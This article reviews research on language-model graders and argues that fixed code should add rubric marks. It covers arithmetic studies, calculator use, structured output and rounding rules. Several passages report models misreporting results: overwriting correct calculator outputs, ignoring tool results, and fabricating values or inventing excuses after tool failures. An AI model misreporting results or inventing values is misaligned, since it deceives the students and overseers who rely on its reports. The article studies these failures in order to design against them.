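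Zhao and colleagues ran the test closest to adding up a mark sheet. They took 50 word problems that end in a sum, such as the number of crayons in several boxes, and added one to six sentences to each, every one with another number to include. All ten open language models they tested became less accurate as the problems got longer. A common error was leaving a number out of the final sum or counting one twice. On a rubric with one-point items, leaving out an awarded mark makes the total one point too low, which is the error Cohn and colleagues saw.

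### Adding with and without written reasoning

Adding two numbers has not been a serious problem for some time. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for sums of two numbers with one to five digits, 100 times for each length, and it got 99% or 100% right every time. Longer lists are a different matter, and there written reasoning makes an enormous difference. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add within a single answer while still getting at least 80% of the totals right:

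| Model | Written reasoning | Longest reliable sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B | No | 6 numbers or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have followed, so the figures for written reasoning are best read as a minimum. Each step also included a lookup, which makes the task harder than adding marks already listed. Adding fifteen or sixteen marks should be easy for a current reasoning model. On the bar-exam essays, only the two reasoning models added up their marks correctly, which fits this pattern.

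Reasoning helps because it lets the model write down intermediate results. But when Dai and Fan's counting test compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, the median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens. In a string of identical items, a model can't tie a written subtotal to the place where it stopped. Marks don't have this problem, because each belongs to a named criterion, and a grader can write "after criterion 4, 7 points". When models had to track named objects as they changed places, reasoning let 12 of 13 follow longer histories, with a median improvement of 4.6-fold.

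Explaining each mark in writing is therefore not enough to make the total reliable. A model may write a paragraph on every criterion and still produce the total in one step, without writing any subtotals. Its reasoning about the quality of the work helps it choose the marks, but doesn't help with the sum unless it also works through the addition.

Systems that mark thousands of answers often run without long reasoning to save time and money, which puts them closer to the first row of the table. There is little evidence on how well the models of late 2026 add without reasoning. Dai and Fan's counts suggest slow progress on the underlying skill, since the median limit grew only 1.6-fold across the release years they covered, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

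### What is different about marks

Almost all of these experiments used bare numbers, symbols or word problems, and none of them had a model mark work. Applying the results to graders is therefore an inference, and marks have features that most of the tests did not include.

A grader's marks are usually surrounded by prose that contains other numbers, such as the points available, the question number and figures from the student's answer. In "2 of 3 points for the second density figure, 0.92", only the 2 belongs in the total. The poor results on counting among distractors suggest that models make mistakes when picking out the right number. Clear labels may help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit in a multiplication, and it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was without labels. Nobody in these studies tried labelling marks.

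The grader has to judge the work while it keeps track of the marks. Dai and Fan tested whether a second task lowers a model's counting limit. Following a chain of references cut Claude Sonnet 5's limit to 67% of its usual value, and applying a rule to a grid may have lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's, but other tasks made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that judging and adding compete.

Weighting requires a multiplication for each item, and some rubrics end with a division by the maximum score. Qiu and colleagues' test of GPT-4 found both much harder than addition. The model got 99% of products right with one-digit numbers, 82% with two-digit numbers and 43% with three-digit numbers. For division, the figures were 94%, 58% and 29%. Multiplying a mark of 3 by a weight of 2 is therefore fairly safe, but converting 47 out of 65 points into a percentage requires a kind of calculation that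 GPT-4 often got wrong. Penalties require subtraction. Sinha and colleagues included negative numbers but don't report whether these caused more errors.

If a model writes the total before the item marks, with no reasoning first, the total can only be an estimate from the work as a whole. The model may then adjust the item marks to fit that estimate.

A model that writes the total last may also base it more on an impression than on addition. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) studied how scores influence one another, and reports the only experiment cited here in which models were grading. GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Its first two scores, for coherence and consistency, had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human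 experts' scores.

Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that once a model has written one score, the next stays close to it. The correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring, because both scores could reflect GPT-4's overall assessment of each summary. In a more direct test, the researchers moved coherence from first place to second, third and fourth in GPT-3.5-Turbo's output and compared the coherence scores with the experts' by Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. Tau was 0.400 in first place, 0.391 in second, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. Earlier scores seem to distort later ones, but the effect in this test was small.

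Neither experiment included a total. If anchoring extends to totals, a grader that has just written several high marks would give a high total whether or not it matched the sum. The grader might also favour familiar numbers. When Stureborg and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 100, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 chose 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92, and almost never rated anything below 60.

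If a grader drops or repeats a mark, its total is off by the value of one item, whereas if it writes down an overall impression instead of adding, its errors should vary in size and lean towards round or common scores. The few published errors fit dropped or repeated marks better. GPT-4's reported errors were all exactly one point, the value of every item on that rubric, and GPT-4V gave a total of 11.5 when the correct sum was 11, a rounder number. A larger set of item marks and declared totals from the same outputs would be enough to test this.

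## Which steps should be taken out of the model, and what should perform them?

The case for moving a step from the model into ordinary code has four premises:

1. Given its inputs, the step has exactly one correct result.
2. A machine can read the inputs.
3. Code produces the result exactly and at negligible cost.
4. The model produces it with some chance of error.

When all four conditions hold, using code removes a source of error and loses nothing. This assumes that the people responsible for the marking want the result the rule produces.

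### Five steps in marking

Adding up item marks meets the premises most easily. Five marks have only one correct sum, structured output puts the marks in named fields, and the wrong totals already described satisfy the fourth premise, at least for the models that produced them. Decimal marks need some care. In the binary arithmetic that most programs use, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, which would miss a threshold of 1. Code can avoid this by counting in whole hundredths of a point.

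A late penalty of "10% per day" can give more than one result, even though it looks just as mechanical. Suppose a script earned 62 out of 100 and arrived 25 hours after the deadline. If part of a day counts as a whole day and the penalty is 10 points per day, the mark falls to 42. If only full days count and the penalty is 10% of the marks earned per day, it falls to 55.8. Someone has to choose one reading before anyone can write the code. A model given the loose rule may apply different readings to different students. A person has to decide whether to grant an extension for illness, but the code can then take the new deadline as an input.

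Converting a total to a grade means looking up the total in a table of boundaries. The only difficulty is rounding. Python's built-in round function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 68.5 becomes 68 and 69.5 becomes 70. A school that rounds halves up has to write that rule into its code.

Code can count the words in a typed essay once someone has defined what counts as a word. "The well-known 3.5% rule" has four words if the code splits at spaces, and six if it also splits at every punctuation mark. If the essay is handwritten, a model has to transcribe it first, and the count depends on the accuracy of the transcription.

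Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion usually fails the test. Two competent examiners can disagree about whether a sentence connects density with buoyancy, and no short program can settle the question, so this step should stay with the model.

### Rules that need some judgement

Some rules mix calculation with judgement. Take the rule "a substantially incomplete answer can earn at most 4 points". Code can apply the cap but can't judge whether an answer is substantially incomplete. The simplest solution is to ask the model that as a yes-or-no question and let code do the rest. For the ice answer, whose item marks add up to 8, a "yes" would give min(8, 4) = 4.

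The school could instead define "substantially incomplete" as meeting fewer than half the criteria, and code could then apply the whole rule. But this definition may not match what the examiners meant. The ice answer meets four of its five criteria, so the cap would not apply to it, even if an examiner considered the missing density figures essential.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, ran into this problem in medicine. Their system uses language models to help produce meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. The model answers detailed questions about how a trial might be biased, and code turns the answers into ratings for five areas. The code then combines these into an overall rating, which is "high risk" if any area is high, "low risk" if all are low, and "some concerns" otherwise. In some contexts, "some concerns" in several areas also justifies an overall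 "high risk". The researchers have not coded that exception, so the program wrongly rates every such trial "some concerns".

For another rating, they let the model choose within limits that code sets. The rating describes how certain a body of evidence is, and it starts at "high" and can drop by up to three levels. Each of five areas has a minimum and a maximum drop. Simply adding the drops could penalise the same flaw twice, and spotting that takes judgement. The code therefore calculates a permitted range:

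lowest drop = the largest of the five minimums
highest drop = the sum of the five maximums, or 3 if that is smaller

Suppose one area requires a drop of exactly 1, another a drop of 1 or 2, and the other three no drop. The model can choose 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much the two problems overlap, and the code rejects any other number.

The researchers also had the model apply some of the coded rules itself. Agreement with the reference on overall risk of bias fell from 20 of 32 results to 6, and the system recognised only 2 of the 13 high-risk results, down from 9. The samples are small, and the ratings for the separate areas also got worse, so errors in applying the final rule don't account for the whole loss. But a short program could apply every rule that the researchers handed back to the model.

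### Four ways to get a total

A marking system can obtain its totals in four ways:

| Arrangement | Sources of error in the total | Cost | Repeatability | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the total directly | Skipped, repeated or misread marks | Almost none | The same marks can give different totals | Marks and total, but no working |
| The model adds in written steps or checks itself | The same slips, usually less often | Extra output for every script | The same marks can give different totals | Marks, subtotals and total |
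| The model decides whether to use a calculator or write code | A skipped call, wrong numbers or a misreported result | An extra exchange whenever it makes a call | Depends on whether and how the model makes the call | A log of the calls it made |
| Fixed code always adds the item marks | Misread marks or a bug | Writing and maintaining the code | The same marks always give the same total | Marks and formula |

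Repeatability here concerns only the addition, since the item marks themselves can still change from one run to the next.

Asking the model to check its own sum repeats the same unreliable process. The check may catch an isolated slip, but the first total is now part of the text. Sinha and colleagues found in a running-sum test that earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely when a model doesn't reason in writing.

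### Programs in place of written arithmetic

Researchers had connected language models to calculators by 2021, and a year later two teams had models write whole programs instead. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few examples of word problems solved by short Python programs. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter ran it. The researchers compared this with asking for an immediate answer and with asking for written steps:

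| Task | Immediate answer | Written steps | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, primary-school word problems | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard, the same problems with one large number | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Object counting | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |

Large numbers reduced accuracy most when the model worked through the steps in writing, mainly because of arithmetic errors. In 16 of the 25 problems examined, Codex's reasoning was nearly the same with small and large numbers. Running the program in an interpreter mattered more than writing the solution as a program. When Codex wrote programs for GSM8K problems but had to predict their output itself, it got only 23.2% right.

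Object counting is the task most like adding up a mark sheet. One example lists furniture, fridges and food, and asks how many vegetables there are. The model decides which items are vegetables and writes their quantities into a labelled list (two potatoes, one cauliflower, one lettuce, one cabbage and two onions), which Python adds up to get 7. The code for adding up a mark sheet is the same for every exam script, so the model doesn't need to write it each time.

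Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, developed nearly the same method in the same month and also tested it on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Codex got 40.4% of them right with written steps and 64.5% with programs. The researchers also tried a smaller change, in which the model kept its written steps and a calculator corrected the equations in them. This raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs. They blame the rigid procedure for finding the equations, which missed many of them and so never passed them to the calculator.

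Programs didn't remove errors in the inputs. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% of them the program used wrong values, in 33% it used the wrong calculation, and in 15% it did both. As *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, an interpreter will run a wrong program as written. New programs written by a model might also delete files, and Chen and colleagues had to stop theirs from loading extra modules. A fixed adding routine that a developer has written and tested doesn't carry this risk.

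In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) went further by having the model determine when to call a tool. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls to a calculator and other tools into ordinary text. They ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained GPT-J on the text containing these calls. When the trained model wrote a call, the system paused generation, ran the tool, inserted the result and resumed.

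On three sets of word problems, Toolformer, a language model that can call a calculator, got 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% right. With calls switched off, the same model scored 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. Toolformer used the calculator for 97.9% of the problems, but it didn't reach that rate on its own. A rule outside the model started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. On a test of factual knowledge, this rule raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%.

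### Why an available calculator isn't enough

A model with a calculator can go wrong in ways that fixed code can't. It may skip the call, give the calculator the wrong numbers or misreport the result. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes how the system adds the tool's result to the text and the model continues from there. The model can misreport the result because it still predicts the final total, though the right answer is now in the text it predicts from.

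Let c be the probability that the model makes the call, a the probability that it then passes the right numbers, r the probability that it reports the result correctly, and u the probability that it adds correctly without help. Ignoring errors that happen to cancel out, the chance of a correct total is:

P = c × a × r + (1 − c) × u

With invented values of c = 0.9, a = 0.99, r = 0.99 and u = 0.85, P is about 0.967. About 58 of 1,752 scripts would get a wrong total, even though the calculator never makes a mistake. If the model skips the calculator mainly on easy sums, u will be higher and the result somewhat better. With fixed code, c is 1 because the code always runs, and r is 1 because the total goes straight into the record. P therefore equals a, the chance that the code reads the right marks.

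Small models often fail to call a tool when they need it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four open models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each without a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it got any of the ten attempts wrong. When given a calculator, Llama-3.2-3B skipped it on 1,559 of the 2,085 problems where it needed help, or 75%. Qwen3-8B skipped it on 140 of 578, or 24%, but also used it on 1,526 problems that it could already solve every time. The models' internal activity often contained information about whether they needed the calculator. Most of the mismatches arose because the decision to call didn't follow that information, so teaching a model to recognise hard sums would not be enough.

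The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model calls the calculator. In the calculator experiments of *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma-3 model never called it under the prompt written for Qwen3 models, so the researchers had to write another. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which introduces a test of decisions about tool use, treats 235 × 48 as easy enough for a model to do without a tool, so models may be especially likely to skip the calculator when adding up a mark sheet.

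Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, also tested larger models, with a calculator they describe as "local, deterministic, and free". One task was to multiply two to seven numbers of up to four digits. Gemma3-27B called the calculator for every problem and got almost all of them right. Mistral-Small-3.1, with 24 billion parameters, called it for 11% of the problems and got 29% right. Llama-3.2-3B called it every time but got almost none right, because it often failed to use the calculator properly. It got 13% right when the researchers let it call the calculator for only a fifth of the problems.

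Setting up the calculation was harder than carrying it out. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved nearly all the multiplication problems but only 65% of the word problems in GSM-Hard, where it first had to work out what to calculate. The calculation for a mark sheet is known in advance, so having the model set it up each time only adds another chance of error.

Xie and colleagues give the clearest example of misreporting. In one version of their system, the model could choose to call a calculator that applied a fixed rule about the precision of the evidence. It made eight calls in the whole run, all with the right inputs, and received correct results, but it replaced four of them with wrong ones in its final output. In one case it changed "serious" to "not serious" after considering only one of the rule's two criteria. Eight calls are too few to estimate a rate, but *When to Trust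 Tools?* (2026) found the same behaviour on a larger scale. For every combination of four models and four sets of difficult problems, at least 15% of the errors were cases in which the model ignored a correct tool result.

Models also accept results they should reject. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that models adopted 35.5% of deliberately corrupted results from a tool that runs code. A model that overrules correct totals and accepts wrong ones can't be relied on to catch a calculator's errors.

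How a tool reports its failures strongly affects how often a model makes something up. Sethi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 tasks in which the tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of the responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined with an invented excuse. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a damaged or missing value. Any code that handles marks should therefore stop with a clear error when a mark is missing, especially if a model will read its output.

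### Will better models make this unnecessary?

Most of the known adding errors come from older models, and the advantage of code has shrunk on easy problems. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, having it write programs instead of written steps raised its score only from 97.0% to 97.4%. The gain was larger on FinQA, which uses questions about financial reports. Scores there rose from 58.2% to 74.0%, even though the researchers accepted slightly inexact answers from the written steps. But few rubrics need calculations like these. Since the leading reasoning models of 2025 could add lists far longer than a mark sheet, a separate adding program might now cause more trouble than it prevents.

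But if code can add the marks correctly with no extra effort, it is worth using even to prevent one wrong total in a million. Checking that a model adds reliably also requires adding the marks in code and comparing the results, and the check would need repeating for each new model, prompt or rubric. Anyone who has that code already has the correct totals and gains nothing by recording the model's instead.

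The weak point of this reply is the word "free". Let m be the chance that the model gets a total wrong, q the chance that the code does, L the harm from a wrong total and k the cost of the code per script. Code is the better choice when:

(m − q) × L > k

If q and k are both zero, any error rate above zero is enough. In practice, the code may fail to find a mark in the model's output. Suppose the model gets one total in 10,000 wrong, while the code fails to read one output in 1,000. Over 2,000 scripts, that averages 0.2 wrong totals from the model and two failures from the code.

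Some of these errors do more harm than others, however, because nobody notices them. If the code stops and reports a missing mark, someone can fix the problem in a minute. But a wrong total from the model looks like any other total, and so does one from code that reads "2 of 3 points" as 3 or treats a missing mark as zero. Structured output makes the code less likely to fail this way, but a mark can still end up in the wrong field.

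Code also needs maintenance. If a teacher adds a sixth criterion and nobody updates the code, every student loses those points, whereas a model that reads the new rubric may include them. A mistake in the code affects the whole class, but it is easier to find and correct than a model's scattered errors, because recalculating one student's total by hand can expose it and a single correction fixes every total.

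For a handful of essays, even a short program can be more trouble than it is worth. A teacher who marks three essays in a chat window can add five marks in a spreadsheet or in their head, so the model still doesn't compute the total.

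## How is a marking system built so that code computes the total?

For a large exam, a program that adds up the marks soon saves more work than it took to write. Schaus and Ronval built one for the handwritten mathematics entrance exam at UCLouvain, a university in Belgium. In their system, published in November 2026, the model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and ordinary code calculates the mark.

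### From a scanned page to a mark

The user first draws a rectangle around each question on a blank exam paper. The program crops the same rectangle from every student's scan and sends the model that image, which shows the printed question and the student's work. The model receives nothing outside the rectangle, so a student who continues an answer in the margin may get too few marks. Schaus and Ronval suggest passing a script to a human if the model finds a reference to another page or gives an unexpected zero.

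The model gets the image, the rubric and general instructions, such as to accept any valid method and ignore crossed-out work. Each criterion has a label, a description and a positive number of points, and the points add up to the maximum for the question. Some of the teachers' original rubrics also deducted points. Schaus and Ronval rewrote them so that every criterion adds points, which keeps the total between zero and the maximum. They adjusted the wording after trying it on no more than five scripts per question.

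The program also uses the labels of the criteria to build a form for the model's reply. The trigonometry question described earlier has five criteria, so its form has seven fields. Two hold text (a justification for the examiner and feedback for the student), and the other five accept only "true" or "false". The model has to fill in all seven, and none takes a number. In the example that Schaus and Ronval print, the justification comes first and the verdicts last, so the model writes its reasons before it gives any verdict.

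To protect the students' privacy, Schaus and Ronval had a language model write the sample answer to this question. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast model from Google, returned "false" only for the case with the missing square root, and the code added up the points:

2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 6 out of 8

### How well the system marked

Schaus and Ronval ran the system on all 1,752 scripts from four exams, which teams of four to seven examiners had already marked. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash and a smaller open model, GLM 5.3 Flash.

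| Exam | Scripts | Correlation with human marks, Gemini | Mean absolute error, Gemini | Same pass or fail result, Gemini | Correlation with human marks, GLM | Mean absolute error, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 435 | 0.97 | 4.7% | 92% | 0.93 | 6.0% |
| Analysis | 437 | 0.94 | 5.6% | 89% | 0.87 | 11.8% |
| Algebra | 438 | 0.94 | 6.0% | 89% | 0.89 | 9.5% |
| Trigonometry | 442 | 0.92 | 7.1% | 85% | 0.77 | 12.8% |

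The errors are percentages of the exam's maximum score. The same code added up both models' marks, so the gap between the models comes from their verdicts. In analysis, for example, GLM on average gave students 4.85 points too many out of 50, often because it accepted steps that looked like the right formula but contained an error.

Examiners' mistakes caused some of the disagreement. They had marked the scripts by clicking rubric items on a screen, and a check of the largest discrepancies found wrong clicks, including some that gave full marks to blank answers. Students had complained about errors that lowered their marks but not about errors that raised them, so the errors in their favour stayed in the reference marks.

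To test repeatability, Schaus and Ronval had Gemini mark the geometry exam four times. The intraclass correlation for a single run was 0.99, and two runs differed by an average of 0.58 points out of 40. Each run contained 12,180 verdicts, and 97.07% of them were the same all four times. But each student's total depends on 28 verdicts, and only 49% of students got the same total in all four runs. If the changes were independent, the figure would be 0.9707²⁸, or 43%. Of the 435 students, 23 passed in some runs and failed in others. All of these differences came from the model's verdicts.

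Because the model never declared a total, the study can't show how much the marks gained from external computation.

### Checking the reply before adding

A program of this kind can be short. This sketch also covers replies that arrive incomplete or damaged:

```
for each answer:
    repeat up to 3 times:
        reply = ask the model for a verdict on every criterion
        if each label appears exactly once
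           and each verdict is a permitted value: stop repeating
    if there is still no valid reply:
        send the answer to a human and go on to the next one

    total = 0, as an exact number
    for each criterion:
        total = total + points that the verdict earns
    apply the floor or cap, if the rubric has one
    shown = total, rounded once

    save the reply, the points, the rule, total and shown
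```

Any other aggregation rule, such as taking the lowest mark, would replace the lines that add up the points.

The program must require a verdict for every criterion, because a missing verdict can easily be counted as a pass. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests models on military planning with rubrics of 74 to 170 items. Its grader lists only the items that a plan fails, and the program counts every other item as passed. If a plan fails 60 requirements but the reply breaks off after 30, the plan gets credit for the other 30. The researchers therefore reject malformed replies and ask again. But a list that leaves out 30 failures can still be well formed, so checking its format won't catch the omission. If the form had a required field for each criterion, the program could detect any that were missing.

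Repeated labels cause a similar problem. Structured output usually comes as JSON, a text format for named fields. If C4 appears in a JSON reply first as "false" and later as "true", Python's standard reader keeps the second value without warning.

Checking for permitted values prevents another common bug. If the model puts the word "false" in quotation marks, the program receives text instead of a logical value. Python treats any non-empty text as true in a condition, so a program without this check would award the points.

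A reply can pass all these checks and still contradict itself, with "C4 is not met" in the justification and "true" in the field for C4. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for marking with rubrics, requires a separate explanation for each verdict, which makes such contradictions easier to find.

The program should ask the model again only when its reply is in the wrong format. If it also repeated the marking whenever a total looked too low, it would favour higher marks. After a few failed attempts, a human should mark the answer, because giving it zero would punish the student for a technical fault.

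The code should store the points for each criterion, and the model often doesn't need them. Schaus and Ronval list the points among the inputs to the prompt, although a yes-or-no verdict doesn't depend on them. They cite research finding that human examiners often form an overall impression and then choose rubric items to match it. A model given the points could do the same, but Schaus and Ronval did not test whether hiding them changes the verdicts. For criteria with partial credit, Autorubric has the model choose a description such as "somewhat clear", which the code converts to a value such as 0.5.

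Saving the individual verdicts lets a teacher correct a weight or a rule later without running the model again. Rao and Callison-Burch had an incomplete record when they worked with RiceChem, a collection of 1,240 answers from college chemistry exams. The data contained the human graders' verdicts and scores but not the points for each criterion, so the researchers had to estimate the points by regression. For three of the four questions, the estimates were close to whole numbers and explained over 98% of the variation in scores. For the fourth, they explained only 54%. Graders had given 13 answers to that question the full 9 points while marking every criterion as unmet, and had adjusted 51 of the 298 scores by hand.

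### A rule for every case

Penalties and unreadable answers force the designer to make choices that a simple sum doesn't require. Suppose a student answers the question about why ice floats, and the rubric now includes a penalty:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that ice is less dense than liquid water | 3 | Not met |
| Describes the open crystal structure of ice | 2 | Met |
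| Gives figures for the two densities | 2 | Cannot assess (illegible) |
| Connects density with buoyancy | 2 | Not met |
| Uses full sentences throughout | 1 | Met |
| Claims that ice is denser than liquid water | −4 | Present |

The points add up to 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. The final score depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No floor, illegible item counts as zero | −1/10 | −10% |
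| No floor, illegible item dropped | −1/8 | −12.5% |
| Floor at zero, illegible item dropped or counted as zero | −1/8 or −1/10, raised to 0 | 0% |
| Equal weights, with half a share deducted for an explicit error | (−0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 | 30% |

Published systems use several of these rules. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set no floor and fail any item that a plan doesn't clearly satisfy, which gives −10%. Autorubric has a floor and by default drops items the model can't assess, but users can choose to count them as zero, partly met or failed. The last row follows *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, which has no separate penalty items. There, the false claim counts as an error on the first criterion and the illegible figures as an omission. That system also has a floor at zero, but this score doesn't reach it.

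Without the false claim, the student would have 3 points and the floor would not matter. The score would be 30% if the illegible item stayed in the 10-point maximum, but 37.5% if it were dropped and the maximum fell to 8. Dropping an item therefore favours a student whose illegible figures were wrong. Schaus and Ronval's form has no "cannot assess" option, so their model has to choose "true" or "false" even when it can't read the answer.

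The rule also has to state where the floor applies. If the same student earns 6 out of 10 on the next question, a floor on each question gives 0 + 6 = 6 points, while a floor on the whole exam gives −1 + 6 = 5.

Whether to have a floor depends on what the score is for. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the Saudi dialect of Arabic, using human scorers. They allow negative scores because they consider a wrong answer with invented details worse than an unhelpful one. The lowest score on a single prompt was −44.8%.

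A floor could have changed their ranking. Kimi K3 came first with an average of 53.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 with 52.6%. Over the 31 prompts, raising negative scores to zero would have added at least 1.4 points to GPT-5.6's average and slightly less to Kimi K3's. That would have narrowed the gap and might have put GPT-5.6 first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues keep the unlimited score and the item verdicts, and apply a floor only if a report needs one.

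Even a complete formula can give results that nobody intended. If a rubric contains only penalties, Autorubric starts the score at 100% and subtracts the penalties. By default, it first drops any items the model can't assess, then decides which formula to use. Suppose a file is damaged, and the model returns "cannot assess" for every positive criterion but "not present" for the penalty. Only the penalty is left, so the file scores 100%. If the model had returned "cannot assess" for the penalty too, the score would be 0%. Rao and Callison-Burch checked their code against examples they had worked out by hand, and the results matched. Such tests show that the code follows the formula, but someone still has to try unusual cases and check whether the results make sense.

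Overlapping criteria can also make a total wrong. One RiceChem question gives 2 points for fully explaining a relationship and 1 for partially explaining it, and the graders intended a student to earn only one of the two. A model that judges each criterion separately may reasonably count a full explanation as a partial one too. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on the partial explanation for only 16% of answers, mostly because it gave credit where they had not. Adding the points for all eight criteria could therefore produce 9 out of 8. A single criterion with three levels (none, partial and full) would prevent this.

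### Half-points, tenths and sevenths

Ordinary binary arithmetic stores halves and quarters exactly, so marks such as 0.5 and 1.5 are safe to use as they are. Other decimals are safer stored as whole hundredths of a point, but multiplying by 100 to convert them can introduce an error. In Python, 4.35 × 100 gives 434.99999999999994, which becomes 434 if the program cuts off the decimals. Reading the mark as text and removing the decimal point avoids this error.

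Whole hundredths don't work for every rubric. In the cancer-care benchmark, each of seven criteria is worth 100/7 points. If the code rounds each share to 14.29, an answer that meets all seven scores 100.03. Python can instead store 100/7 as an exact fraction, and seven of those add up to exactly 100. The researchers used ordinary arithmetic, but they calculated each score before rounding and treated differences smaller than 0.00000001 points as no change. That is precise enough for comparing models. For a pass mark, comparing exact fractions is safer, because ordinary arithmetic might put a total that should be 50 slightly below it.

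Rounding more than once can change a result. The Belgian geometry exam has four questions and a pass mark of 20 out of 40. A student with 4.5 points on each question scores 18 and fails. If the code first rounded each question up to 5, the student would score 20 and pass.

The rule for rounding halves also matters, and binary storage can interfere with it. Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67 at two decimal places because the stored number is slightly smaller than 2.675. Across many marks, the choice of rule can change a study's findings. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used a set of learners' essays in which 46.8% of the averaged human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. One model, the Decider, seemed to mark 0.46 levels too low when these ratings were rounded up. It was 0.23 levels too low against the unrounded averages and showed almost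 no difference against ratings rounded down.

### One call or many?

Schaus and Ronval's model marks all the criteria for a question in one call, while Autorubric makes a separate call for each criterion. The Belgian exams take about 6,100 calls at one per question. At one per criterion, they would take about 41,000, and each call would have to include the image again.

Separate calls keep the model's verdict on one criterion from influencing the next. Whether this improves accuracy seems to depend on the length of the work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models. With research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, putting several criteria in one call changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. With records of AI systems writing software, which averaged 49,400 tokens, every model became less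 accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, and many lost more than ten percentage points.

Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to evidence scattered across a long record, but combined calls save the most tokens on long records. Five separate calls would send a 49,400-token record five times, for a total of 247,000 tokens. A single-page exam answer is closer to the research reports than to these long records, although neither test used handwriting.

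In their study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch measured what the two methods cost. Three fast models gave verdicts on 5,003 pairs of an answer and a criterion, first with a separate call for each criterion and later with the whole rubric at once. These approximate costs follow from the ratios they report:

| Model | Separate calls | Whole rubric at once | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $1.00 | 45% |
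| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | $11.50 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $3.40 | 18% |

DeepSeek's saving may be smaller because a different mix of providers handled the second run and charged more. The savings are modest for the number of calls, partly because the models still have to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. The method also made little difference to how the three models compared with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only probabilities. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from theirs in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 7 of 27 with whole rubrics.

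A combined call therefore seems reasonable for short answers, and a teacher can check this by marking a few dozen scripts both ways. Separate calls are safer for long work. In either case, the code must have every verdict before it computes the total.

### A second total in the feedback

The form keeps numbers out of the verdicts, but the model can still put them in its feedback to the student. It can write "You earned 6.5 out of 8" while the code records 6, leaving the student unable to tell which total counts. Schaus and Ronval's printed feedback contains no score, but the form doesn't prevent one, and the prompt includes the point values the model would need to calculate it. They tested whether feedback matched the right student's answer, and a model picked the correct paragraph out of five for 90% of scripts. This test doesn't show whether the feedback agrees with the recorded mark.

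If the prompt leaves out the points, the model has none to add up, and telling it not to write scores makes a total less likely. It may still write one, so the code should also search the feedback before a student sees it. The search should look for phrases such as "out of 8", "points" and "full marks", including numbers written as words and the equivalents in the language of the exam. It should not match every number, because mathematics feedback is full of them. If the search finds such a phrase, the program can ask for new feedback and keep the verdicts as they are.

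Xie and colleagues found that a model can misreport even a correct result, so giving the model the correct total to repeat would reintroduce a source of error that the design had removed. The program can instead print the total itself, on a separate line above the feedback.

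## How much more reliable does assessment become when code does the adding?

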